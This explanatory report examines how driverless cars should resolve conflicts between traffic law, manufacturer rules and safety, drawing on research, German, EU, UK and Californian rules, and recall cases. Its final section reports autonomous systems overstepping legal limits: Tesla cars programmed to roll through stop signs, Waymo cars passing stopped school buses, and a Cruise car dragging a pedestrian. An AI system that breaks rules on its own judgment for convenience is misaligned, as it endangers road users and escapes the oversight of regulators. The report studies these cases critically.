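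Arguments that draw on more than one party create a stranger problem. Under the formal definition, argument *A* beats argument *B* if at least one party contributed only to *A*, and every such party outranks every party that contributed only to *B*. If nobody contributed only to *B*, there are no ranks to compare and *A* wins automatically. Suppose the law requires drivers to wait behind a "casualty vehicle" and the manufacturer's norms define the lorry as one. This joint argument for waiting would defeat the manufacturer's own standing rule even in fog, where the manufacturer is supposed to prevail, so the car would wait when the ranking was meant to make it cross.

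Liao and colleagues guard against one kind of abuse. If the manufacturer prevails "in an emergency", it can't win by calling every blocked lane an emergency when another party's definition defeats that claim, but this safeguard offers no protection if no other party has defined the word.

A conflict can remain after all three steps. One ranking rule might favour the manufacturer in fog and another might favour the law near schools, which leaves the conflict unresolved on a foggy road outside a school. Liao and colleagues suggest two responses without choosing between them. Jiminy could leave the options unrestricted and let the car decide, or it could pass on the obligations from the largest group of extensions that contains no dilemma. In the lorry case, each such group would contain a single extension, so choosing a group would mean choosing between waiting and crossing.

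A car may also run out of time, because the number of candidate extensions grows exponentially from one level to the next. For self-driving vehicles, Liao and colleagues propose starting at the lowest level and improving the recommendation until a deadline. This approach is practical, but a car with a slower processor might never reach the ranking rules, so it could behave differently from a car with a faster processor on the same road.

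The larger gap is that Liao and colleagues assume the ranking rules already exist and leave their source to each field of application. Their first two steps are valuable because they can make an ordering unnecessary. When those steps fail, Jiminy applies an ordering that somebody else has to justify.

### Ranking by legal force

One possible source is the law, because legal rules differ in how binding they are. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, use this difference to help designers adapt a British car for the United States. They give each rule two numbers, one for its country and one for its legal force.

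| Force | Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Mandatory or prohibitive | Britain prohibits turning at a red light |
| 3 | Desirable | British drivers should keep a two-second gap |
| 2 | Recommended | Britain recommends headlights in poor daytime visibility |
| 1 | Permissible | The US rules allow a turn at a red light |

When two rules conflict, the one with more force prevails. The British ban on turning at a red light has a force of 4 and the American permission to do so has a force of 1, so the adapted car waits at red lights even where it could lawfully turn. If the rules have equal force, the rule of the country where the car will be used prevails. Driving on the left and driving on the right both have a force of 4, so the car follows the American rule and drives on the right.

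Designers using the ranking can keep as much of the British design as possible, switch completely to the rules of the country with priority, or satisfy every requirement of both countries that doesn't conflict. The choice matters when only one country has a particular rule. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, only Britain requires an energy-absorbing bonnet, so a cautious manufacturer would keep it, while one that switched completely could drop it.

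Ranking by force is transparent and comes from a public authority. It works tolerably well between countries, because a car that doesn't turn at a red light breaks neither country's law. Within a single country it would go badly wrong, because exceptions are usually permissions. In the exception variant of the lorry case, the ban on crossing the solid line would have a force of 4 and the permission to cross when the lane is blocked would have a force of 1, so the ban would always override the exception. Jiminy instead lets permissions defeat obligations, which is much closer to how traffic codes work.

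The method also has no obvious place for the manufacturer's standing rule. The rule has no legal force, so it would presumably rank below all four levels, and the car would wait behind the lorry in any weather. If the company's wording counted instead, "never stand in an open lane" would get a 4 and tie with the solid line. The tie-break by country would not help, because both rules apply on the same road. Legal force indicates how firmly the legislator insists on a rule in general, but it is a poor guide to the harm a particular breach would do.

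An alternative is to rank the reasons behind the rules. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) links each norm to a legal or ethical principle and ranks the principles to determine which argument prevails. Its introductory example is an accident involving a driver and a pet dog. The law protects the driver first because it ranks the safety of citizens above pets, which it treats as property. If software replaces the driver, that reason no longer applies, and it would be absurd to protect the software before the dog just because it is now the "driver". An ordering borrowed from human driving may therefore need a new justification.

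Principles do little to resolve the lorry case. Both rules exist largely to prevent injuries, so ranking life above property or convenience doesn't favour either one. Yu and Lu allow designers to use their own preferences if these are compatible with the principles, or if the principles cannot settle the conflict. That restriction is sensible, but it returns the decision to the manufacturer in the hard cases.

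### The Moral Machine and its limits

If neither the parties nor the law supplies an ordering, developers might ask the public. The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018. Participants chose between two outcomes of a crash that a driverless car could not avoid. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) note that the experiment revealed substantial differences between cultures, but they consider its stark scenarios a poor guide to routine driving.

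It doesn't answer the question in the lorry case, which is whether a car should break a traffic rule to reduce a risk. Participants only chose who would be hit. Some of the pedestrians were crossing illegally, but this tested whether people would give lawbreakers less protection.

Answers to such questions also depend on whose place people imagine themselves in. Liao and colleagues cite research on cars that would sacrifice their one passenger to save several pedestrians. People would prefer such cars on the road when they think as pedestrians, but they would rather not buy one. Surveys of passengers and oncoming drivers might similarly produce opposite orderings for the solid line and the standing rule.

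### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues chose a situation much closer to the lorry case. They interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, in fields including motion planning, law, ethics and psychology. The experts watched a video of a car taking its passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in view.

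The researchers asked what the people in the scene would do next and why. They then sorted the answers using 13 kinds of reason they had identified from earlier, more general questions. These included safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort and fairness.

Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who predicted overtaking gave a wider range of reasons, especially saving time, and several expected a human driver to take over and pass the cyclist. Some also volunteered an opinion about what the car *should* do. Only one, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said it should stay behind. At least six thought it should overtake despite the lines. They worried that following would hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger or make the cyclist uncomfortable, and some thought following could create new dangers.

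Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety came first for the experts, while legal compliance was conditional and often gave way to other aims. They propose three guidelines:

1. The car must always put safety first.
2. Where strict compliance gets in the way of legitimate aims such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do the practical thing, provided that safety is fully maintained.
3. Obeying the law remains the default, but limited departures may be justified when a rule conflicts with something more important.

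The evidence for this ordering is rather thin, because the researchers inferred it from which reasons the experts gave and how they combined them. They didn't ask the experts to rank safety against the law in the part of the interview they analysed. They later asked whether the passenger's, the cyclist's or the road policymaker's intentions mattered most, and which of three manoeuvres was best. Those answers would be more useful here, but the researchers left them for a later paper.

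The experts also made different assumptions. One thought that British law allowed drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, and so saw no conflict with the law. Those who expected a human to take over relied on an option that a car without a driver lacks. The classification of the answers also looks uncertain in places, because the paper describes one expert both as a principled supporter of strict rule-following and as someone who would accept overtaking across the lines. A few such cases matter in a sample of 18 people, who were recruited through the researchers' networks and referrals and mostly worked in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States.

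Even if we accept the ordering, "safety first" does not decide the lorry case, because waiting behind the lorry and crossing each put somebody at risk. Under the guideline, developers compare the risks before they consult the traffic code, and which risk is greater depends on the bend, the fog and the traffic. In the cyclist case, one expert cited safety as a reason to stay behind, because overtaking is risky, and another cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic.

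The second guideline goes further than the lorry case requires, because it would let comfort or efficiency override the law as long as safety is "fully maintained". Crossing into the oncoming lane nearly always adds some risk, so the guideline would hardly ever permit it if read strictly, but a loose reading would let a car cross a solid line because its passenger was late. Many of the experts might well accept that, but it is a much bigger departure from the traffic code than crossing to avoid a collision.

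### Fitting a rulebook to people's choices

Another way to use human judgement is to show people trajectories and look for an ordering that matches their choices. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) do this with 19 driving rules. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to order that many rules, so they sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. Their default ordering puts rules critical to safety first and rules about the road's structure second. The next groups cover safer and smoother driving, making the car's intentions clear to others, and precautions against future danger. Progress and passenger comfort come last.

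They tested the ordering on an existing dataset, the Reasonable Crowd, which contains 92 traffic scenarios. Each has several possible trajectories, and people had compared these in pairs. In one pair, for instance, eight people preferred the first trajectory and two preferred the second. Chang and colleagues combined such votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trajectory *i* a strength *s*ᵢ:

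$$P(i \text{ is preferred to } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

If only that pair existed, the first trajectory would be four times as strong as the second, since 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The default ordering agreed with the combined human preference on 80.9% of pairs, and a random forest, a machine learning model trained on the data, agreed on 82.3%. The median individual agreed with the combined preference only about 84% of the time, so the default ordering did about as well as could reasonably be expected.

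Chang and colleagues then fitted a separate ordering to each scenario. Their algorithm tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with people's choices, and repeats until no swap helps. Agreement rose to 86.0%, or 85.1% when the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups.

In one scenario, for example, several pedestrians come close to the car, and the default ordering favours an evasive manoeuvre that gives them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues say this is because the pedestrians, not the car, had closed the gap. The fitted ordering therefore ranks predictability above extra distance. The explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the distance rule itself needs changing, so that the car isn't penalised for a gap that somebody else closed. Swapping the two groups in the ordering would also make the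 car less willing to move over when the car itself had closed the gap.

This experiment supports the idea that priorities depend on the situation, but it doesn't show that safety should rank above the law, because Chang and colleagues kept the safety-critical group at the top throughout the fitting. They also don't describe testing the fitted orderings on choices that weren't used in the fitting. The four movable groups can be ordered in 24 ways for each scenario, and picking the best of 24 will improve the score somewhat even if the differences are partly noise. An ordering fitted to one scenario also can't guide the car in a new one unless the car can tell which known scenario the new one resembles.

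The results are even less informative about the lorry. None of the 19 rules forbids standing in an open lane. The closest is the rule about making progress, which the researchers had to leave out of the comparison because of limitations in the dataset. Under the full default ordering, progress ranks well below keeping to the correct side of the road, so the car would wait. That ranking comes from how Chang and colleagues arranged the groups, not from people's choices.

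Small changes in measurement also affected the results. By default, a car breaks the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road if any part of it is on the wrong side. When Chang and colleagues counted only the position of the car's centre, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons, and agreement with people's choices fell by about two percentage points. Researchers who measure breaches differently could therefore fit different orderings to the same human choices.

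Combining votes can hide disagreement as well. Suppose three people rank the options behind the lorry:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wait | Cross at once | Wait a minute, then cross |
| Ben | Cross at once | Wait a minute, then cross | Wait |
| Carla | Wait a minute, then cross | Wait | Cross at once |

Two of the three prefer waiting to crossing at once, two prefer crossing at once to crossing after a minute, and two prefer crossing after a minute to waiting, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three options the same strength, as if people had no clear preference, even though every pair has a two-thirds majority. This is one good reason for Liao and colleagues to distrust majority rule.

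### Who has the authority to rank

A sceptic could object that none of these methods gives anyone the right to set the order. The manufacturer has an interest in the outcome, the user did not write the traffic code, and a panel of experts represents only its own members. Liao and colleagues' comparison with international law supports this objection, because no sovereign country can rank its own laws above another's.

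That comparison is weak for the two rules in the lorry case. Unlike a sovereign country, a car manufacturer is subject to the law wherever its cars drive. A legislature can forbid a company rule, require it or specify when it prevails, and the company has no such power over the legislature. Bulygin's observation about permissions, which Liao and colleagues cite, depends on such a hierarchy. The objection is stronger for conflicts between two countries, or between two users who want different things from the same car.

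The legislature has the authority to rank traffic law against a manufacturer's safety rule, and some statutes contain their own rankings. A legislature can still rank them badly. For example, it could require cars to wait behind broken-down lorries even after blind bends, which would be legally valid but dangerous. But other road users can find out what the ranking is and vote against the people who made it, which they can't do with a company's engineers.

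The case is harder when the legislature has said nothing, and the manufacturer will usually choose the ordering. Its engineers often know most about how the car behaves, which is a reason to listen to them, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk a stranger in the oncoming lane should bear to make a passenger safer. Yu and Lu's restriction is a reasonable minimum, because it allows designers' preferences only where legal and ethical principles permit them or don't settle the question. It would be better still if the manufacturer had to show a regulator the ordering and the reasons for it before the car went on the road.

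The other objection is that people's preferences do not show what is right. Liao and colleagues mention David Hume's point that what is cannot by itself establish what ought to be. If most people would cross the solid line, it doesn't follow that crossing is right, since they may be impatient or may underestimate the danger. The same objection applies to the "moral judge" who corrects the learning agent described by Baum and colleagues. People's behaviour is no better a guide than their opinions. Chang and colleagues describe a video in which a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and interpret this as comfort taking priority over keeping to the correct side. An ordering fitted to that drive would rank comfort above a rule that protects oncoming drivers.

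One expert in the cyclist study was willing to let a car depart from the speed limit when keeping to it would be more dangerous, but said that a car should obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore them. On this view, safety can justify breaking a rule but local habit can't.

Preferences can still serve as evidence. If nearly all drivers expect a car to go round a broken-down lorry, a car that waits may surprise them, which can cause collisions. People's choices can also reveal a consideration the engineers overlooked, as with the pedestrians who had closed the gap themselves. In both cases the developers can check the reason behind the preference, by measuring how drivers react to a waiting car or by asking who caused the danger. A preference for crossing based only on the passenger's hurry would fail that check, however many people shared it.

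## What the law requires when obeying a traffic rule is unsafe

Legislatures can decide whether traffic law or safety takes priority, and several authorities have now written rules for driverless cars. Germany comes closest to a ranking that would settle the lorry case. Rules elsewhere require cars to obey traffic law and protect people, and mostly leave officials to decide what happens when a car cannot do both.

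### Germany's stop-and-ask rule

In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in areas that a state authority has approved. The new section 1e lists what such a vehicle's equipment must be able to do. The Library of Congress (2021) summarises these requirements in English. Four items in the section's second paragraph are relevant to conflicts between rules.

| Number | What the equipment must be able to do |
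|---|---|
| 2 | Obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and avoid or reduce harm in accidents |
| 3 | Put the car into a minimal-risk state if it could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law |
| 4 | In that case, propose manoeuvres to a human supervisor and send the data needed to judge them |
| 5 | Refuse any manoeuvre specified by the supervisor that would endanger people |

Number 2 also requires a car that cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another to take their importance into account, with human life having the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

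The "technical supervisor" is a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving but need not watch the car constantly. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the upper house's print of the bill, defines the minimal-risk state as one in which the car stops in the safest place possible and switches on its hazard lights.

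If German law lets drivers cross a solid line when the lane is blocked, as Bogdoll and colleagues report, the car can simply go round the lorry. Section 1e matters when no exception applies, as in the bare variant. The car then proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a lawful way to continue and finds none, because the lorry fills the lane and the line is solid.
2. It stops in the safest place it can reach, with its hazard lights on.
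3. It proposes to the supervisor that it pass the lorry in the oncoming lane, and sends the data it has about the road.
4. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and must release it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
5. The car crosses the line, still steering itself.

Number 4 applies when the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, so a proposal for continuing will normally involve a breach. This suggests that the supervisor is not limited to releasing lawful manoeuvres. But the section does not expressly make the released manoeuvre lawful, and a court might still have to settle whether it is.

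German law therefore ranks the solid line above the standing rule while the car is acting alone, but lets a human reverse the order. Stopping in a live lane carries its own risk, though the requirement to stop in the "safest place possible" reduces it somewhat. A car that recognises the lorry early could stop well short of it, before a blind bend rather than just after, so that drivers behind have more time to see its hazard lights.

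If a van comes up behind too fast to stop, the accident-avoidance duty in number 2 applies, because the car now has to escape a collision and number 3 is only about continuing a journey. Number 2 ranks interests such as life and property, not traffic rules, and it lists obeying the rules and avoiding harm together. The most sensible reading is that the car may cross the line if the oncoming lane is clear, since somebody in the van could die and staying behind the line protects no comparable interest.

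### The UN and EU approval rules

The international rules mainly concern whether a type of vehicle may go on sale, and cover individual manoeuvres in less detail. UN News reported the approval of the global rules in June 2026, but the UN regulation is not yet in force. Governments have six months to object under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

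A companion text, the global technical regulation, is meant to suit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American trade group, quoted two requirements from the draft regulation early that year: the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and the system "shall comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law". As quoted, neither requirement has an exception for when it conflicts with the other. The phrase about relevant law may allow whatever exceptions a country already recognises, in which case the car could legally break a traffic rule to avoid a collision in some countries but not in others.

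The Alliance objects that both requirements are absolute, even though traffic laws often call for judgment. It proposes a standard of "unreasonable risk" instead. Manufacturers have an interest in a looser standard, but the point about judgment is sound. A test of unreasonable risk would let an engineer compare waiting with crossing, which the two absolute requirements do not allow.

According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both UN texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after sale. A manufacturer would therefore have to explain to an approval authority how its cars treat blocked lanes. That review is a good place to argue about which priorities should come first, but it doesn't provide a ranking.

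The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has been binding in the EU since 2022. It requires the driving system to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life" and, separately, to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. The second requirement contains no exception for safety. The first suggests that the car may break a traffic rule when obeying it would seriously endanger someone, but a manufacturer that relied on this reading would be taking a legal risk. The Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), changed some definitions and added rules for automated parking but did not change either requirement.

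Like the German Act, the EU regulation forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. It also forbids ranking the lives of people outside the car below those of its occupants. In the lorry example, a manufacturer could not justify crossing by counting only the danger to the car's passengers from behind and ignoring the danger to an oncoming motorcyclist.

The regulation also allows a remote operator, who may confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes but may not drive the car. After an emergency stop, the operator can have the car move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A car passing a lorry at an average of 30 km/h travels about 33 metres in the 4 seconds it is over the line. At 6 km/h, the same distance would take 20 seconds.

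A more awkward EU provision allows a car to leave a minimal risk condition only once a person or the car's own checks have confirmed that the cause is gone. Under the German Act, the blocked lane puts the car into a minimal-risk state. Read literally, the two texts together would require an EU-approved car in Germany to stop because of the lorry and, apart from creeping, stay there until the lorry left, even if the supervisor had approved the crossing. On a more lenient reading, the cause of the stop was the lack of permission to cross, so the supervisor's approval removes it.

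### Britain's unranked principles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely" and "legally". Under the Act, a car travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. An infraction is roughly anything that would be an offence if a human driver did it.

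The definition of "legally" tolerates some breaches but does not distinguish between them by reason. Crossing a line to avoid a collision could add as much to the risk of infractions as crossing it because the car misread the paint. If a developer's cars broke a rule deliberately, even for good reasons, those breaches would therefore use up part of the same allowance as breaches caused by poor cameras.

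Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles to guide authorisation. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on ten draft principles in June 2026 with *Automated vehicles* (2026), and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives 9 September as the closing date. The first is to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, and the sixth includes seeking to minimise risk to occupants and other road users. The draft does not rank one above the other, and the minister must have "particular regard" to all ten.

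The broken-down lorry causes little trouble in Britain, because the Highway Code lets drivers cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle if it is safe. But that exception does not cover a lorry moving at walking pace after the bend. In that case, the first principle favours staying behind, while the sixth may favour getting past quickly.

The draft sets a general standard that cars must be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, so one could try to settle the conflict by asking what such a driver would do. The tenth principle makes this harder because it requires any human data used for comparison to sufficiently represent drivers who "follow traffic rules". This sensibly keeps speeding drivers out of the benchmark, but it also tends to leave out careful drivers who cross a line on the road for a good reason.

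### California's notices

California deals with the breach after it has happened. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance", according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A DMV spokesperson quoted in the Miami Herald says the new process closes a gap in how moving violations by driverless cars are handled.

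The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026) warns that a company may lose its driverless permit if it fails to do so. The DMV then investigates and decides "what remediation, if any, is required", according to a statement reported by The Washington Times (2026). If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

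If an officer sees the car cross the solid line to pass the lorry, the officer can decide that the crossing was sensible and not send a notice. If the officer does send one, the DMV can accept the company's explanation and require no change. Both can therefore take safety into account, but neither has to, and the company learns what they decide only after its car has crossed. Over many notices, the DMV's decisions might establish something like an ordering of priorities, provided it publishes its reasons. Otherwise, each manufacturer would learn only from its own cases, and a cautious one might have its cars wait in every such situation.

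### The defence of necessity

The law has long recognised a defence of *necessity* for people who break a rule to prevent something worse. In German law, the danger must be present and impossible to avert in another way, and the interest protected must substantially outweigh the interest harmed. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal codes, similarly requires that the harm avoided be greater than the harm the broken law is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the legislature has already dealt with the situation, and someone who carelessly created the emergency may also lose it.

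A human driver who swerves over the line to avoid the speeding van would have a strong case, but one who crosses on an empty, straight road after two seconds behind the lorry would have a weak case, because there is hardly any danger to avert. Just after a blind bend in fog, the danger is real even if no vehicle has appeared yet, and a court could reasonably decide for or against the driver.

The necessity defence fits less well when a company has programmed the choice beforehand. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (2017), Filippo Santoni de Sio distinguishes justification, where the act was right, from excuse, where the act was wrong but the law makes allowance for the pressure the person was under. An engineer who has months to write a crossing rule is under no such pressure, so only justification could help.

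Justification is also hard to apply to a programmed rule, because no danger is present when the engineer writes it and the company still has other ways to prevent one. The defence excuses or justifies a single act on its facts, but a rule that makes a whole fleet cross solid lines in certain conditions looks much more like an amendment to the traffic code, which a company has no authority to make.

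The best reply is that a court should look at when the car crosses, not when somebody wrote the code. A driving instructor who teaches pupils to swerve if a van is about to hit them breaks no law by planning ahead. If the software crosses only when the danger is present, no safer option exists and the balance of harm is clear, the planning seems to count in the company's favour. This argument works well for the van but less well for a general instruction to pass broken-down lorries, because the software would then often cross for convenience in cases where the defence does not apply.

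Even a well-drafted instruction has to respect the rights of the people it would endanger. Ivó Coca-Vila's *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations* (2018) uses criminal law's theory of justification to reject the idea that cars should simply minimise total harm. People who have nothing to do with a danger have rights that limit how much of it others may shift onto them. A small reduction in total risk would therefore not justify moving danger onto oncoming drivers. The German requirement that the protected interest *substantially* outweigh the interest harmed has a similar effect.

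One possible answer, that such risks partly even out among drivers, is fairly persuasive for tiny risks but much less so when the car can detect a particular motorcyclist coming.

Germany's stop-and-ask rule also makes it harder for companies there to plead necessity. The legislature has already provided a procedure for journeys that can continue only unlawfully, as when a lane is blocked, so a company whose cars went ahead without asking the supervisor could hardly argue that it had no other option. Necessity would apply mainly to emergencies that develop faster than a supervisor can answer.

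### Who answers for a deliberate breach

None of these systems relies on punishing a passenger who was not driving. The British Act is the most explicit about this. A "user-in-charge", meaning a person in the car who could take control but isn't driving, generally commits no offence through the way the car drives. Responsibility for the driving moves to a company the government has authorised to take it on.

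| Place | Who judges whether the breach was acceptable | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The technical supervisor beforehand, a court afterwards | The car's keeper for injuries, and the supervisor for their own duties |
| EU | The approval authority for the design, national authorities for the manoeuvre | The manufacturer for the system's safety |
| Britain | The minister at authorisation, the regulator afterwards | The authorised company |
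| California | The police officer, then the DMV | The manufacturer |

In Germany, the car's keeper, usually whoever runs the fleet, has to compensate people the car injures whether or not anyone was at fault. An injured driver therefore doesn't have to prove that crossing the line was unreasonable. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout the system's life, even after approval.

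In claims that do depend on fault, courts can accept that someone broke a traffic rule for safety. In *Tedla v. Ellman*, a 1939 New York case, a car hit a brother and sister walking along a highway at night. They were walking on the side prohibited by statute because traffic was much heavier on the other side. The court refused to treat them as negligent merely because they had broken the statute. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, likewise excuses a breach when obeying would have carried a greater risk of physical harm.

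This excuse comes close to ranking physical safety above the traffic rule, but it only affects who pays after an injury. A regulator could still suspend a permit. The company would also need evidence that waiting was more dangerous than crossing. Under the invented collision figures used earlier, crossing is riskier, so the excuse would fail.

Such evidence may be missing, because the EU regulation requires cars to store the start and end of an intentional lane crossing only if another event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, follows within 30 seconds. A car could therefore cross a solid line without incident and keep no record of why. The car must record its requests to a remote operator, so crossings that a human approved would be easier to trace. In Britain, the consultation leaves explainability out of the safety principles on the grounds that other rules can handle it better,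 so those rules will need to cover deliberate breaches of traffic law.

### Conflicts the provisions do not rank

Like "safety first", putting human life first does not determine what a car should do when both options endanger life. The German and EU bans on weighing personal characteristics rule out choosing by age or sex, but they do not establish whether the number of people matters.

Small risks are harder still. If life had absolute priority, even a small risk to it would override the lower-ranked rules, so those rules would hardly ever matter, as in any strict ranking. The EU regulation suggests an overall benchmark of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a fleet could meet it while consistently choosing the worse option behind lorries, because it spends so little time there.

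In all of these orderings, the manufacturer's standing rule counts only as a way of meeting the company's legal duty to keep risk acceptably low. An authority would therefore have to assess how dangerous it would be for the car to stay stopped in the lane.

Germany's instruction to stop when the journey can continue only unlawfully also works only if the car has somewhere acceptable to stop. Suppose the lorry breaks down just beyond a railway crossing, traffic closes up behind, and the car is left on the tracks. The safest place to stop is past the lorry, on the other side of the solid line. The car then has to break a traffic rule to make the stop that section 1e prescribes as the alternative to breaking one. Few courts would blame a company whose car got off the tracks, but they would have to decide for themselves that getting off the tracks takes priority over obeying the solid line.

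## Rule conflicts and fallbacks on real roads

Self-driving cars have broken traffic rules on public roads many times, but few of the documented cases resemble a moral dilemma. In most of them, the car could have obeyed every important rule but misread the scene or applied a badly chosen priority. The best evidence comes from recall reports, in which companies must describe safety defects they find in their vehicles to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of a self-driving car is usually just a software update.

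### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through stop signs. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for rolling through a stop. The driver had to have switched the feature on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility had to be good, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition wasn't met, the car came to a complete stop.

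Tesla had in effect written its own exception to the traffic code. When all seven conditions held, the car put a smoother journey ahead of the law. This wasn't a dilemma, because the car could always have stopped with a few seconds' delay.

The conditions were a serious attempt to limit the breach to places where it would do little harm, and Tesla knew of no collisions. Elon Musk replied on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). But two of the conditions depend on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop is most useful when the car has missed someone.

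After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the feature on all 53,822 affected cars. This apparently didn't solve the problem, because a year later, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the software. Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops at stop signs among the reasons.

### Waymo and the school buses

The Waymo school bus recall is much closer to the lorry case, because a company rule conflicted with a traffic law. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to remain stopped. Waymo's software also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software had classified them as blocking the bus.

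In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The rule about priority vehicles already existed but had not caused this problem before. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the problem and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

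This conflict was resolvable, and often it is probably not a real one, because a bus that is picking up children isn't trying to drive off, so a car waiting for it is not holding it up. If an ambulance had been stuck behind the car, the two rules would really have conflicted, but the car should normally still have stayed where it was, because a child might have stepped out from beside the bus.

The wrong priority may have been in the software long before August 2025 without affecting how the cars behaved. Engineers can find a hidden ranking only with tests that produce the conflict it resolves, and in this case a change to a different part of the software produced that conflict. Anyone who updates a car's predictions therefore needs to retest its priorities too.

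### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed and kept going. Waymo acknowledged that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping.

The company gave no reason, but the limitation to faster roads suggests a concern that a car stopping in a fast lane may be hit from behind, as in the lorry case. If the software was weighing that danger against the danger of losing control in the water, this is the best example here of a real clash between safety rules. It still isn't a convincing dilemma, because the drivers behind would have to stop for the same flood, and a car that brakes early with its hazard lights on may even help them.

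Waymo first responded by avoiding the conflict. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, and it began work on a permanent remedy. This matches Marcus's advice to prevent conflicts in advance. A manufacturer can make such changes for 3,791 cars within a day, although its passengers lose some journeys.

### When the car misreads the scene

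A sound ordering of rules does not help if the car misidentifies what has happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her along the road.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either moved the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and directed the car to pull over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software had lost track of the pedestrian and did not detect her under the car, even though her legs were partly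 in a camera's view.

Clearing the lane after a crash serves the same purpose as the standing rule, but it matters less than not moving a car with a person underneath. Cruise said it wanted the car to stay still in this situation. The crash was therefore a failure of perception that only looked like a conflict between two safety rules. It also shows that a fallback can cause harm. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged the woman.

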